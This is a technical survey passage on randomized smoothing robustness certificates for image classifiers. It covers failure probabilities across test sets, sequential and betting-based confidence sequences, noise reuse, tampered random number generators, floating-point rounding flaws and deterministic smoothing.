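The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. Increasing σ made the system less accurate without making it noticeably more robust. The retrained network at σ = 0.25 did no better than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, and against one of the attacks it did worse than a network with no smoothing at all. The system resisted all three attacks better when it voted over fewer copies.

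Maho and colleagues attribute the last result to how the attacks work. All three search for the boundary between two classes and rely on the classifier giving consistent answers there. A small vote gives erratic answers near the boundary, which misleads the search.

This explanation is also a reason for caution about the result. The attacks were built for deterministic classifiers, and an attack can fail even when the perturbations it searches for exist. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that had looked strong for similar reasons. The factor of 30 is probably also due in large part to the attackers' limited access to the network. With full access, even Cohen and colleagues' flawed attack succeeded within twice the certified radius on about half of the images. The two experiments used different networks and noise levels, so the comparison is rough.

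The measurements also use a shortcut that makes the attacks look somewhat weaker. To save computing time, Maho and colleagues accepted an image as adversarial at the 80% level once 80% of the noisy copies in a vote had wrong labels. But a majority vote among 100 copies goes wrong 80% of the time when each copy has only about a 55% chance of a wrong label. If the boundary is flat, the stricter requirement would add only about 0.1 to the length of a perturbation at their noise levels, so it can't account for the factor of 30.

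Salman and colleagues found that sample size had the opposite effect. They ran the strongest version of their attack on smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, then classified the altered images with PREDICT at several values of n. Accuracy under attack rose with n because PREDICT abstained less often.

The two results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Salman and colleagues treated every abstention as a failure, so with a small vote they counted many images as failures even though g was still right on them. Maho and colleagues used a majority vote without abstentions and measured how far the attacks had to move an image. Their attacks also relied on the system's noisy answers to guide the search, while the attacks used by Salman and colleagues could follow the network's gradients, which the noise in the votes did not affect. A small vote can therefore hinder an attacker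 who sees only the returned labels, but it mainly causes more abstentions when the attacker has a copy of the network.

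## What the failure probability covers across many inputs and repeated sampling

Proposition 2 limits the chance of a false certificate to α for one run of CERTIFY on one input, but researchers usually certify a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates was at most 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. For their 500 ImageNet images, it was at most 0.5. These bounds hold even if the runs are not independent, because expected values still add.

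The 99.9% confidence level applies to each run, not to the whole list of results. If every CIFAR-10 image had the highest failure probability that Proposition 2 allows, 0.1%, then 10,000 independent runs would produce at least one false certificate with probability 99.995%.

### Approximate certified accuracy

The true certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly everywhere within distance r. It depends on the exact values of g, so papers instead report the approximate certified accuracy, Cohen and colleagues' term for the share of images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. Their 49% for ImageNet at radius 0.5 is an approximate certified accuracy.

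The approximate figure can be wrong in either direction. It is too low if CERTIFY abstains on images where g is in fact correct and robust, or reports too small a radius for them. It is too high if some of the certificates are false. Theorem 6 of Cohen and colleagues limits the second error. Suppose CERTIFY runs independently on m images and Y of them receive the correct label and a large enough radius. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise that CERTIFY draws,

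true certified accuracy ≥ (1/(1 − α)) × ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

Here ρ is a second failure probability, which the experimenter chooses for the statement about the whole test set.

The proof separates the images on which g is correct and robust at radius r from the rest. Each of the rest enters the count Y with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities can exceed its expected value, then gives a cap on how many of them Y includes. The cap fails with probability at most ρ. When it holds, Y minus the cap is no more than the number of correctly certified images, which can't exceed the number of robust images in the test set. In the formula, α bounds the expected share of false certificates, and the next two terms allow for the actual share being higher by chance.

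With m = 500, α = ρ = 0.001 and an observed 49%, the three subtracted terms are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points. This leaves 47.91%, and since the number of images must be a whole number, g must be correct and robust on at least 240 of the 500, or 48%. The correction shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 images it is about a quarter of a percentage point, so an observed 43% guarantees about 42.8%.

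Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected values for an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. The two curves were nearly identical, so the researchers left the correction out of their other results.

The bound is stated for one radius at a time, but a similar argument covers the whole curve. If CERTIFY returns the correct label with a radius of at least r, and g is not robust at r, then that certificate is false. So k false certificates can raise the curve by at most k images at any radius. In 500 independent runs at α = 0.001, the chance of more than four false certificates is at most about 0.02%. With very high confidence, no point on the ImageNet curve is more than four images, or 0.8 percentage points, too high.

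Theorem 6 applies only to the particular images in the test set. For an accuracy near 49%, a random sample of 500 images has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The choice of images therefore adds much more uncertainty than the possibility of false certificates.

### Why α is not the share of false certificates

The failure probability α limits the number of false certificates relative to all runs of CERTIFY, including those that abstain or return a smaller radius. If few runs succeed, much more than one in a thousand of the resulting certificates can be false, even at α = 0.001.

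At a large radius, g might be robust on only 20 of 10,000 inputs. CERTIFY can falsely certify each of the other 9,980 with probability up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates could be as high as about ten. Even if CERTIFY also certifies all 20 robust inputs, about a third of its roughly 30 certificates at this radius would then be false.

| Inputs on which g is robust, out of 10,000 | Expected false certificates, at most | Share of certificates that could be false |
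|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% |

The table assumes that CERTIFY certifies every robust input. If it misses some, the share can be higher still.

Theorem 6 already accounts for false certificates. If 30 of 10,000 inputs receive a certificate, the formula guarantees only that g is robust on at least 6 of them. Published results are rarely so extreme. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5, about 800 images passed at a radius of 1.5, so ten false certificates would be just over 1% of those.

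Actual error rates are usually far below these limits, because an input's error rate comes close to α only if its top-class probability is almost exactly at the threshold for the radius being certified. Certifying a radius of 1.0 with σ = 0.5 requires a p_A of at least Φ(2), or 97.7%. An input with a p_A of 97.6% has a radius of 0.989 by Theorem 1. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY would return a radius of 1.0 or more for it only about once in a hundred million runs.

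Ten false certificates would require nearly all 9,980 non-robust inputs to have top-class probabilities just below the threshold. If those probabilities were spread evenly between 50% and 97.7%, the expected number of false certificates would be about 0.003. This estimate also assumes the worst case, in which g's true radius is never larger than the one from Theorem 1.

The reassurance depends on how the inputs are distributed, and Proposition 2 gives no guarantee about that. Someone could assemble a test set of inputs just below the threshold, on purpose or by accident. A developer who certifies thousands of inputs and then displays only the few largest radii is selecting results based partly on the sampled noise, so α does not limit the failure rate among the displayed results.

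### Making every certificate true at once

Some uses require every certificate in a list to be true. If CERTIFY runs on m inputs with a failure probability of α/m each, the chance that any of the m certificates is false is at most α. This follows from the union bound, under which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent.

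For 10,000 inputs and an overall α of 0.001, each run is allowed a failure probability of one in ten million. With 100,000 copies per input, this stricter limit reduces the certified radius only slightly. Even for a unanimous vote, the radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Knowing that the runs are independent would hardly help, because it would raise the allowed failure probability per run by only about 0.05%.

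Image segmentation needs many certificates for a single input, because the network labels every pixel. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) studies collective certificates, which give a lower limit on how many of the labels stay the same when an attacker makes a single limited change to the image. The simplest method certifies each pixel separately and counts those whose radius exceeds the attacker's limit. The count is reliable only if all the counted certificates are true.

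A label map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 labels. Certifying each one at α = 0.001 could produce about 50 false certificates on average. Dividing α by the number of pixels leaves each pixel a failure probability of about two in a hundred million. Lowering α this way has a larger effect when the sample is small. With 100 noisy copies, the largest certifiable radius for any pixel falls from 1.50σ to 0.98σ, and a pixel needs at least 26 copies instead of 10 to get a certificate.

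Ordinary smoothing uses the same noisy copies to certify every pixel, since each run of the network labels the whole image. An unlucky sample can therefore produce false certificates for many pixels at once. The union bound still holds, but Theorem 6 would not, because it requires independent runs.

Schuchardt and colleagues report that SegCertify, an earlier segmentation method, uses Sture Holm's 1979 correction to relax the α/m threshold for pixels after the first. For a chosen radius, it ranks the pixels from strongest to weakest evidence. The first must pass the test at α/m, the second at α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. The overall failure probability is still at most α without assuming independence, and the procedure certifies at least as many pixels as testing them all at α/m.

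Schuchardt and colleagues' method strengthens the collective certificate by using a different noise distribution for each region of the image, with weak noise near that region and strong noise further away. An attacker then has to divide a limited perturbation between regions. However, the system must draw separate noisy copies of the image for each region's distribution. This produces more certificates from more samples, all of which must still fit within one overall failure probability.

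### Sampling until the certificate succeeds

Proposition 2 is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If CERTIFY abstains after 100,000 copies, or returns a radius slightly smaller than a developer wants, drawing more copies would give a better estimate, but the proposition would not cover a second test. Voráček explains that the first test already uses all of the allowed failure probability.

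Let x lie exactly on the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, so that each class has probability one half and every certificate for x is false. If the developer reruns CERTIFY with fresh noise after each abstention, the probability of a false certificate after N runs can reach 1 − (1 − α)^N. The same is true for an attacker who repeats a query.

Adding the new copies to the old ones doesn't solve the problem. If the developer tests the pooled votes after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 copies and stops at the first success, the chance of a false certificate is almost 0.4%, close to four times the stated α. If the developer tests after every copy and continues indefinitely, a false certificate is certain. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The largest deviations of a running average from its true value shrink slightly more slowly than the width of an ordinary confidence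 interval, so one of them eventually falls outside it.

Stopping early is safe if it can only lead to an abstention. If the first ten copies of an image get ten different labels, a developer can abstain without drawing the other 99,990, because abstaining can't create a false certificate. But the guarantee no longer holds if the developer gets extra chances to certify the image.

### Splitting α over planned stages

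One remedy is to plan the attempts in advance and give each a share of α. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach. As Voráček describes the method, it tries to certify a chosen radius with 100 noisy copies of the input, then 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000, stopping as soon as one attempt succeeds. Each of the four attempts may wrongly certify the radius with probability at most α/4, so by the union bound the whole procedure does so with probability at most α.

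Easy images now need only 100 copies, but Voráček objects that splitting the failure probability equally weakens the early stages, where it matters most because the samples are small. At α = 0.001, the split lowers the largest radius that 100 copies can certify from 1.50σ to 1.41σ. The gaps between stages are also large, so an image that needs 1,100 copies isn't certified until the 10,000-copy stage. If the last stage fails, the method abstains, even if the image was close to being certified.

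Voráček uses a better schedule with no last stage, testing the votes each time the sample doubles. The test after 2^k copies has a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities are α/2 after two copies, α/6 after four, α/12 after eight, and so on, and they add up to exactly α. They shrink slowly enough that the test after 131,072 copies still has a failure probability of α/306, which reduces the certified radius only slightly.

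The result is a confidence sequence, which provides an interval after every copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true probability, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee at only one sample size. A developer using a confidence sequence can therefore check the interval at any time and stop for any reason, including that the certificate has just succeeded.

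Voráček proves that the doubling schedule gives intervals whose width shrinks at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. A simpler schedule, which tests after every copy and gives each test a smaller share of α than the last, would produce wider intervals in the long run.

### The betting construction

Voráček's second confidence sequence uses an imaginary betting game to test whether the candidate class has some probability p. A player bets on the label that f gives each noisy copy. A stake on the candidate class returns 1/p times its value if f gives the copy that label, and a stake on "any other label" returns 1/(1 − p) times its value if f does not. The player starts with one unit of money and, for each copy, divides all the money they have between the two bets.

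If the true probability is p, the game is fair. A player who bets a share q of their wealth on the candidate class and the rest against it multiplies their wealth by q/p with probability p, and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p. The expected multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1 for any q. If the true probability differs from p, a player who bets well can greatly increase their wealth, so a large increase is evidence against p.

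By Ville's inequality, if a player's wealth starts at 1, can never be negative and doesn't grow on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A player who stops on reaching 1/α still has an expected wealth of at most 1, so 1/α times the probability of getting there can't exceed 1. With α = 0.001, a player in a fair game reaches a wealth of 1,000 with probability at most 0.001, no matter how long they play. The procedure rejects p as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

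The procedure then repeats four steps for each noisy copy:

1. Estimate the probability of the candidate class as q = (H + ½)/(t + 1), where t is the number of copies so far and H is the number that received the candidate label.
2. Stake a share q of the wealth on the candidate class and 1 − q on the alternative.
3. Run f on the next copy and update the wealth.
4. Reject every p whose game has reached a wealth of 1/α.

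Because of the added ½ and 1, the player never bets everything on one outcome, so the other outcome can't bankrupt them. The following table shows the player's wealth for p = 0.5 when every copy receives the candidate label.

| Copy | Share staked on the candidate class | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 83% | 2.5 |
| 4 | 88% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 95% | 180 |
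| 12 | 96% | 660 |
| 13 | 96% | 1,270 |

After 13 unanimous votes the wealth exceeds 1,000, so the procedure rejects one half as a possible value. With a sample size fixed in advance, ten unanimous votes would be enough. The procedure needs three more because it allows stopping at any time. If the sixth copy had received a different label, that one dissenting vote would have cut the wealth from 7.9 to 1.3.

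In principle, the procedure has to play a separate game for every p between 0 and 1. But the stakes depend only on the votes, so one record of them serves for every game. The wealth after t copies is

W(p) = (product of the shares staked on the outcomes that occurred) / ( p^H (1 − p)^(t − H) ).

The logarithm of this wealth is a convex function of p, with its minimum at the observed share H/t. The values of p that the procedure has not rejected therefore form an interval, and bisection can find its endpoints.

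To decide whether an image has a radius of at least r, the procedure compares the interval with the threshold Φ(r/σ). It certifies the radius once the whole interval lies above the threshold and stops without certifying once the whole interval lies below. For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the threshold is 69.1%, and 25 unanimous votes are enough to certify, whereas a procedure with a fixed sample size needs 19.

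Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a smoothed WideResNet, a standard image network, at σ = 1. Each figure is the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether an image can be certified at the given radius.

| Radius | Four planned stages (Horváth and colleagues) | Doubling-type schedule | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
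| 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

In this experiment, the schedule enlarged the sample by 10% between tests instead of doubling it. Betting did slightly better than the schedule at all three radii, although in theory its intervals shrink at a slower rate.

How many fewer copies betting needs depends on the network. When Voráček retrained the model, betting needed an average of 2,206 copies at radius 0.5 and the planned stages needed 4,150, so the ratio between them fell from 3.7 to 1.9. All of these averages are far below the usual 100,000 copies, because most images are far from the threshold and need only a small sample.

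These savings apply to a yes-or-no question about one radius. Finding the largest radius for each image still requires a precise estimate of p_A. On the same network, narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 copies per image with either confidence sequence and about 769,000 with the planned stages. A confidence sequence also has a failure probability α for each input, so the expected number of false certificates over 10,000 images can still be as high as ten.

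### Reusing the same noise

Suppose a developer draws 100,000 noise patterns once and adds them to every image in the test set. Each individual certificate is as reliable as before, because the noise has the correct distribution for each image. The expected number of false certificates is still at most αm, and the union bound still holds. But the results for different images are no longer independent, so Theorem 6 no longer applies.

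In the extreme case where all 500 test images are nearly identical, one unlucky draw of shared noise can make all 500 certificates false. The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but this can mean a 0.001 probability that all 500 are false. With fresh noise for each image, more than four false certificates are very unlikely. Real test images differ, so the dependence between their results with shared noise is probably weak, but Theorem 6 gives no way to account for it. Generating new noise for each image avoids the problem.

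Reusing noise across versions of a network has a clearer benefit. Developers often compress a trained network before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantization) or deleting the smallest weights (pruning). Each change produces a new base classifier, so the old certificates are no longer valid. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to update the certificates without starting again.

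The method estimates the disparity ζ, the probability that the old and new networks give different labels to the same noisy copy of x. If the old network returns a class with probability at least p_low, the new one returns it with probability at least p_low − ζ. The certified radius for the new smoothed classifier is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p_low − ζ_high), where ζ_high is an upper confidence bound on ζ.

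To estimate ζ, the method stores the old network's labels and the random seeds from the first certification. It then regenerates the same noisy copies, runs only the new network on them and counts the disagreements. With new noise, it would have to run both networks, which takes twice as long. Estimating ζ also takes fewer samples than estimating a typical p_A, because ζ is close to zero. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes 41,500 samples if its true value is 5%, and 216,900 if it is 50%.

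The two estimates now depend on the same noise, so their errors are not independent. Ugare and colleagues therefore use the union bound in their Theorem 4. If the bound on p_A fails with probability at most α and the bound on ζ fails with probability at most α_ζ, the new certificate fails with probability at most α + α_ζ. They set α and α_ζ to 0.001 each, and allowed ordinary certification a failure probability of 0.002 to make the comparison fair.

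For 8-bit quantization, the average upper bound on ζ was 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.006 for an ImageNet network. Subtracting 0.009 from p_low reduces the radius only from 1.28σ to 1.23σ when p_low is 0.9, but from 2.58σ to 2.20σ when p_low is 0.995. The method therefore certifies the new network in the ordinary way when p_low is above a cutoff of 0.99 or 0.995.

On CIFAR-10, the method cut the time for 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours at the same average radius. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. In one comparison, the time fell from 27.82 hours to 22.45 hours. For an ImageNet network with a fifth of its weights removed, the method was slower than starting from scratch at two of the three noise levels, because the old and new networks disagreed too often.

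If a developer derives ten compressed networks from one original and updates an image's certificate for each, the chance that any of the ten certificates is false is at most α + 10α_ζ, or 1.1%. The certificates share one bound on the original p_A, so its failure probability α is counted only once. With ten separate certifications, each with a failure probability of up to 0.002, that chance could reach 2%. But if the shared bound is too high, it can make all ten certificates false.

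This calculation requires that the choice of new networks not depend on the stored noise. Ordinary quantization and pruning meet this condition. Ugare and colleagues also have in mind tuning tools that try one compressed version after another and measure certified accuracy at each step. If such a tool reuses the same noise, its later choices depend on how earlier versions performed on that noise, and Theorem 4 doesn't cover networks chosen this way. Using fresh noise for each version and dividing α among the versions restores the guarantee.

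Publishing the seeds creates a more serious problem. Ugare and colleagues expect developers to distribute them with certified networks so that others can modify the networks and recertify them. Anyone who has the seeds could build a network that agrees with the original on every stored noisy copy of an image and returns a different label everywhere else. The method would count no disagreements and issue a certificate for the original label, although the new smoothed classifier never returns that label. A recipient who doesn't trust the supplier of a modified network should therefore estimate ζ with noise drawn after receiving the network.

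## When the noise is not truly random or the arithmetic is not exact

Proposition 2 limits the chance of a false certificate to α, provided that CERTIFY draws independent, exactly Gaussian noise and calculates without rounding. In practice, programs take their noise from pseudorandom number generators, deterministic formulas whose output looks random, and calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits in the usual single precision. The failure probability α accounts only for an unlucky sample. It does not explicitly account for rounding errors, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) point out in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, or for defective noise.

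### What each assumption does

The half-space argument compares two Gaussian distributions, so the radius formula is valid only if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose a faulty program draws noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 while CERTIFY uses σ = 0.5, and the base classifier is linear with its boundary 1 away from the input. About 99.4% of the noisy copies then fall on the correct side. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY reports a radius of about 1.23, which is larger than the distance to the boundary, so nearly every certificate it issues for this input is false.

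The binomial bound in this example correctly limits the vote share under the noise that the program drew, but Theorem 1 then converts that share into a radius using the wrong σ. A larger sample would only bring the reported radius closer to 1.25, and a smaller α would hardly change it.

The binomial bound requires independent noise samples. If a broken generator added the same noise pattern to every copy of the input, the vote would always be unanimous, and CERTIFY would return a radius of 3.81σ. If p_A were 0.6 with a single rival class, Theorem 1 would give a radius of only 0.25σ, and the unanimous label would be the rival's in 40% of runs.

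The base classifier must also label each copy separately. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards. A developer could cause a milder form of this problem by accidentally leaving a network in training mode, where batch normalisation, a common component, makes each label depend on the other copies in the batch.

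The following table lists the assumptions that α leaves out, including two from earlier sections.

| Assumption | What needs it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ | Half-space argument | A correct vote share gives a wrong radius |
| Adding the noise to x causes no rounding | Half-space argument | A noisy copy can reveal which image it came from |
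| The noisy copies are independent | Binomial bound | The bound is too high more often than α allows |
| f labels each copy without regard to the others | Binomial bound | The bound is too high more often than α allows |
| Nobody chose f or x knowing the noise | Binomial bound | Someone can fit f or x to the sample |
| The sampling plan allows for every attempt | Binomial bound | Repeated attempts push the error rate above α |
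| The radius calculation never rounds up | Reported radius | The radius is slightly too large |

### A compromised random number generator

An attacker could deliberately break the assumption that the noise is truly random. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) considers a victim who certifies an untampered network with untampered code, and an attacker who controls only the source of random numbers, for example through a software library or a cloud service. Inflated radii would lead the victim to trust fragile predictions, while reduced radii would waste computing time or cause abstentions.

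There is a precedent in cryptography. The US National Security Agency promoted Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator with a hidden weakness, for a national standard, and the company RSA made it the default in one of its security libraries.

The researchers certified 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They first replaced the Gaussian noise with other distributions, a change that a victim might notice because accuracy fell. Of the 374 images that the system classified correctly with Gaussian noise, only 128 were still correct with uniform noise. The researchers then altered the generator more subtly by changing some bits of the random integers that the software converts into Gaussian values. This made the noise lopsided or changed how tightly it clustered around zero.

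The next table shows the strongest variant and the two that were hardest to detect. The last column gives the results of a simple test of whether ones and zeros are equally common. A sound generator should pass at least 980 times out of 1,000.

| Generator | Largest increase in radius | Images whose radius grew by more than half | Frequency test passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All noise values positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
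| Slightly lopsided noise | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Noise slightly too close to zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 |
| Unmodified (PCG64) | – | – | 991 |

If all the noise is positive, every copy is brighter than the original image. The copies then cluster around a brighter image at a Euclidean distance of about 11 from the original, so the vote contains little information about the original's neighbourhood.

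The 81-fold increase is the largest for any image. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.80, so that image's genuine radius must have been 0.01 or less. Many radii barely changed, and about a quarter shrank. Dahiya and colleagues measured only accuracy and radii. They relied on the success rates of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet attack beyond the certified radius to assess the danger of an inflated radius.

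The claim that standard tests miss the attack holds only for short inputs. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes 15 tests for random number generators used in cryptography and recommends a minimum input of only 100 bits for three of them. At short lengths these three tests missed both subtle variants, whose pass rates fell clearly only above 100,000 bits. With a million bits, they detected every variant. The variant behind the 81-fold figure is therefore easy to catch with enough data, and the variants that are hard to catch do less damage.

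One CIFAR-10 certificate with 10,000 copies uses about 31 million noise values, so there is plenty of data to test. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing the finished Gaussian values, about 100,000 at a time, because an attacker could also tamper with the step that converts a good generator's integers into Gaussian noise. A single test of this kind is not enough, because the variant with noise slightly too close to zero passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard check for Gaussian shape, on 5,000 values.

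### Rounding in the radius

Even with perfect noise, rounding can make the computed radius larger than the true one. Jin and colleagues looked for perturbations larger than the true radius but within the computed one. They mainly attacked linear classifiers, whose exact radius is the distance to the boundary. They moved each input straight towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

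On random linear classifiers, the search succeeded about half of the time when ordinary software, which also rounds, measured the length of the perturbation, and about 5% of the time when a guaranteed upper limit on the true length replaced that measurement. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the highest success rates were 23% with the measured length and 0.16% with the upper limit.

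These violations are usually tiny. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and a perturbation of length 333.6087764918924 succeeded. Large errors occurred only with extreme inputs, such as values in the billions. Interval arithmetic can prevent these violations by carrying a lower and an upper limit through every calculation, so that the program can report the lower limit of the radius. It reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. For smoothing, applying interval arithmetic to the formula σΦ⁻¹(p_low) would require almost no extra computation, but it would not correct errors in the noise.

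Jin and colleagues also report attacking smoothed classifiers on MNIST, with success rates of up to 21%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and doubt that rounding caused it. The attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each image and counted a success if any of them lost a single majority vote. Some of these losses would happen by chance, as they would when a deployed vote is queried repeatedly.

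The published figures support this objection. At the highest noise level, the success rate fell from 21% with 100 copies to 5% with 10,000. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not affect rounding errors, so the experiment is weak evidence of a floating-point problem.

### Rounding in the noise

Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem with adding noise to the image. Computers round a floating-point sum to a number they can represent, and the possible results depend on the starting value. The last digits of a noisy pixel can therefore reveal its original value.

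A base classifier can be built to exploit floating-point rounding. It takes a single number x and returns 1 if subtracting 210/255 from x and adding it back gives exactly x. In real arithmetic this is always true. In floating-point arithmetic it is true for practically every noisy copy of 210/255 but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, CERTIFY returns class 1 at the input 210/255 with a radius of 1.9. (The paper's demonstration uses a cruder bound than Clopper–Pearson and gives 1.26.) But the smoothed classifier returns class 0 at the input 0, which is 0.82 away. If the noise were exactly Gaussian, a unanimous vote at 210/255 would imply a probability of at least 98% for class 1 at 0.

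The problem grows with the number of pixels. Voráček and Hein compare a typical CIFAR-10 image with a version in which no value differs by more than 2/255. In theory, at σ = 1, the two noise distributions share at least 82% of their probability. But if half of the values each have at most a 99% chance of being reachable from both images, the probability that a whole noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is only about 2 in 10 million. The half-space argument depends on this overlap, which almost disappears in floating-point arithmetic.

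They then built a classifier that receives a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though every image has an adversarial perturbation of length at most 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images in advance could build this behaviour into an otherwise normal network to pass an inspection.

Rounding inside the network causes no such difficulty. Theorem 1 holds for any f, so f can be the function the computer actually calculates, with all its rounding, as long as the computer calculates the same function for every copy.

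### The repair and its cost

The repair avoids adding floating-point noise. Digital images have only 256 brightness levels, so Voráček and Hein round each noisy value to the nearest level on an extended version of the same scale before f receives it. Theorem 1 still applies because the rounding counts as part of f.

Each noisy value now has a limited number of possible results, so the program can calculate their probabilities in advance to high precision and then draw the results directly using random 64-bit integers. The chance that even one value is incorrect in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image is below 4 in a million, small enough to add to α. In the single-number example, this method reduces the certified radius to 0.6, which is consistent with the change of class at a distance of 0.82.

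The next table gives their certification times per image, with 100,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Ordinary noise | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, fresh noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

The repair adds almost no computing time only if all the images share the same noise, but then Theorem 6 doesn't apply to the test set. Drawing fresh noise for each image made certification about 3 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 15 times slower on ImageNet, although Voráček and Hein regard the slow sampling as an implementation issue.

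It is unclear whether common implementations have adopted the repair. Voráček and Hein published their repair as a modification of Salman and colleagues' code, but a year later Dahiya and colleagues still started from Cohen and colleagues' original code. In 2022, Jin and colleagues knew of no certified system in deployment.

The repaired method still assumes that the random integers are as good as fair coin tosses. Voráček and Hein suggest a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. If f is efficient, so is CERTIFY. CERTIFY therefore cannot fail noticeably more often on any image with such a generator than with true randomness, because its results could then be used to distinguish the two.

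### How likely these failures are without an attacker

For ordinary networks, rounding in the noise seems to make little difference. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with both methods, using networks that Salman and colleagues had trained. In their main comparison, the number of images certified at each radius differed by at most two. We would expect this if the networks ignore the last digits of their inputs. The agreement doesn't prove that the ordinary certificates are true, because the votes were compared only at the test images, and a certificate also covers every image nearby.

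Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found a similar pattern for a different kind of certificate, which limits how quickly a network's scores can change. Rounding inside the network does matter for these certificates, but a search of three normally trained networks found no false ones at the usual radii. False certificates existed only at radii of about two millionths or less. After Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, with little loss of accuracy, the search found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates at the usual radii.

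Accidental errors can still be severe in unusual networks. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* describes a toy example from 2025 in which tiny weights made an older program calculate that the network's scores could not change.

Widely used random number generators also appear sound when nobody has tampered with them. In Dahiya and colleagues' tests, PCG64, Philox and SFC64 met the NIST pass rate on nearly every test with a million bits. The older Mersenne Twister failed most of the tests, and it failed even the simple comparison of the number of ones and zeros every time. That is surprising for such a widely used generator, so the cause may have been the way the test program read its output.

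Careless setup is a more likely cause of accidental problems. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined the main machine-learning frameworks and found seeds based on a fixed string or the system time, and little statistical checking of the generators. A second run of CERTIFY with the same seed repeats the same noise, so it can't independently check the first, although a fixed seed doesn't distort the noise's Gaussian shape. A predictable seed also lets an attacker tailor an image or a network to the noise in advance.

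Prabhu and colleagues present RNGGuard, a tool that finds calls to random functions in a library and replaces the insecure ones while the program runs. In their tests on the PyTorch framework, enforcing fixed rules slowed programs moderately, and testing the random numbers as the programs ran slowed them significantly.

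## Robustness guarantees with no sampling layer or with a different one

If the smoothing noise can take only a few thousand values, a computer can try them all and count the vote exactly. This removes the sampling error, the failure probability α and the need for a trustworthy random number generator. Other methods still give probabilistic guarantees, but the probability is over something other than CERTIFY's noise, such as the choice of future images, so two "95%" guarantees can mean quite different things.

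### Counting the whole vote

Voráček notes that smoothing becomes deterministic when the noise comes from a small, discrete set. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a way to do this for digital images with any base classifier. Earlier deterministic versions worked only for simple base classifiers, such as linear ones, or for other kinds of attack, such as those confined to one patch of the image.

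Their method cuts the range from 0 to 1 at a splitting point and replaces each pixel value with the midpoint of the piece that contains it, instead of adding noise. If the splitting point is above 1, the range stays whole, so the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value.

Suppose pixels have only five brightness levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and there are five equally likely splitting points. The table shows what happens to a pixel of brightness 0.25, and to the same pixel after an attacker raises it to 0.5.

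| Splitting point | Noisy value of 0.25 | Noisy value of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.6875 |
| 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.875 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

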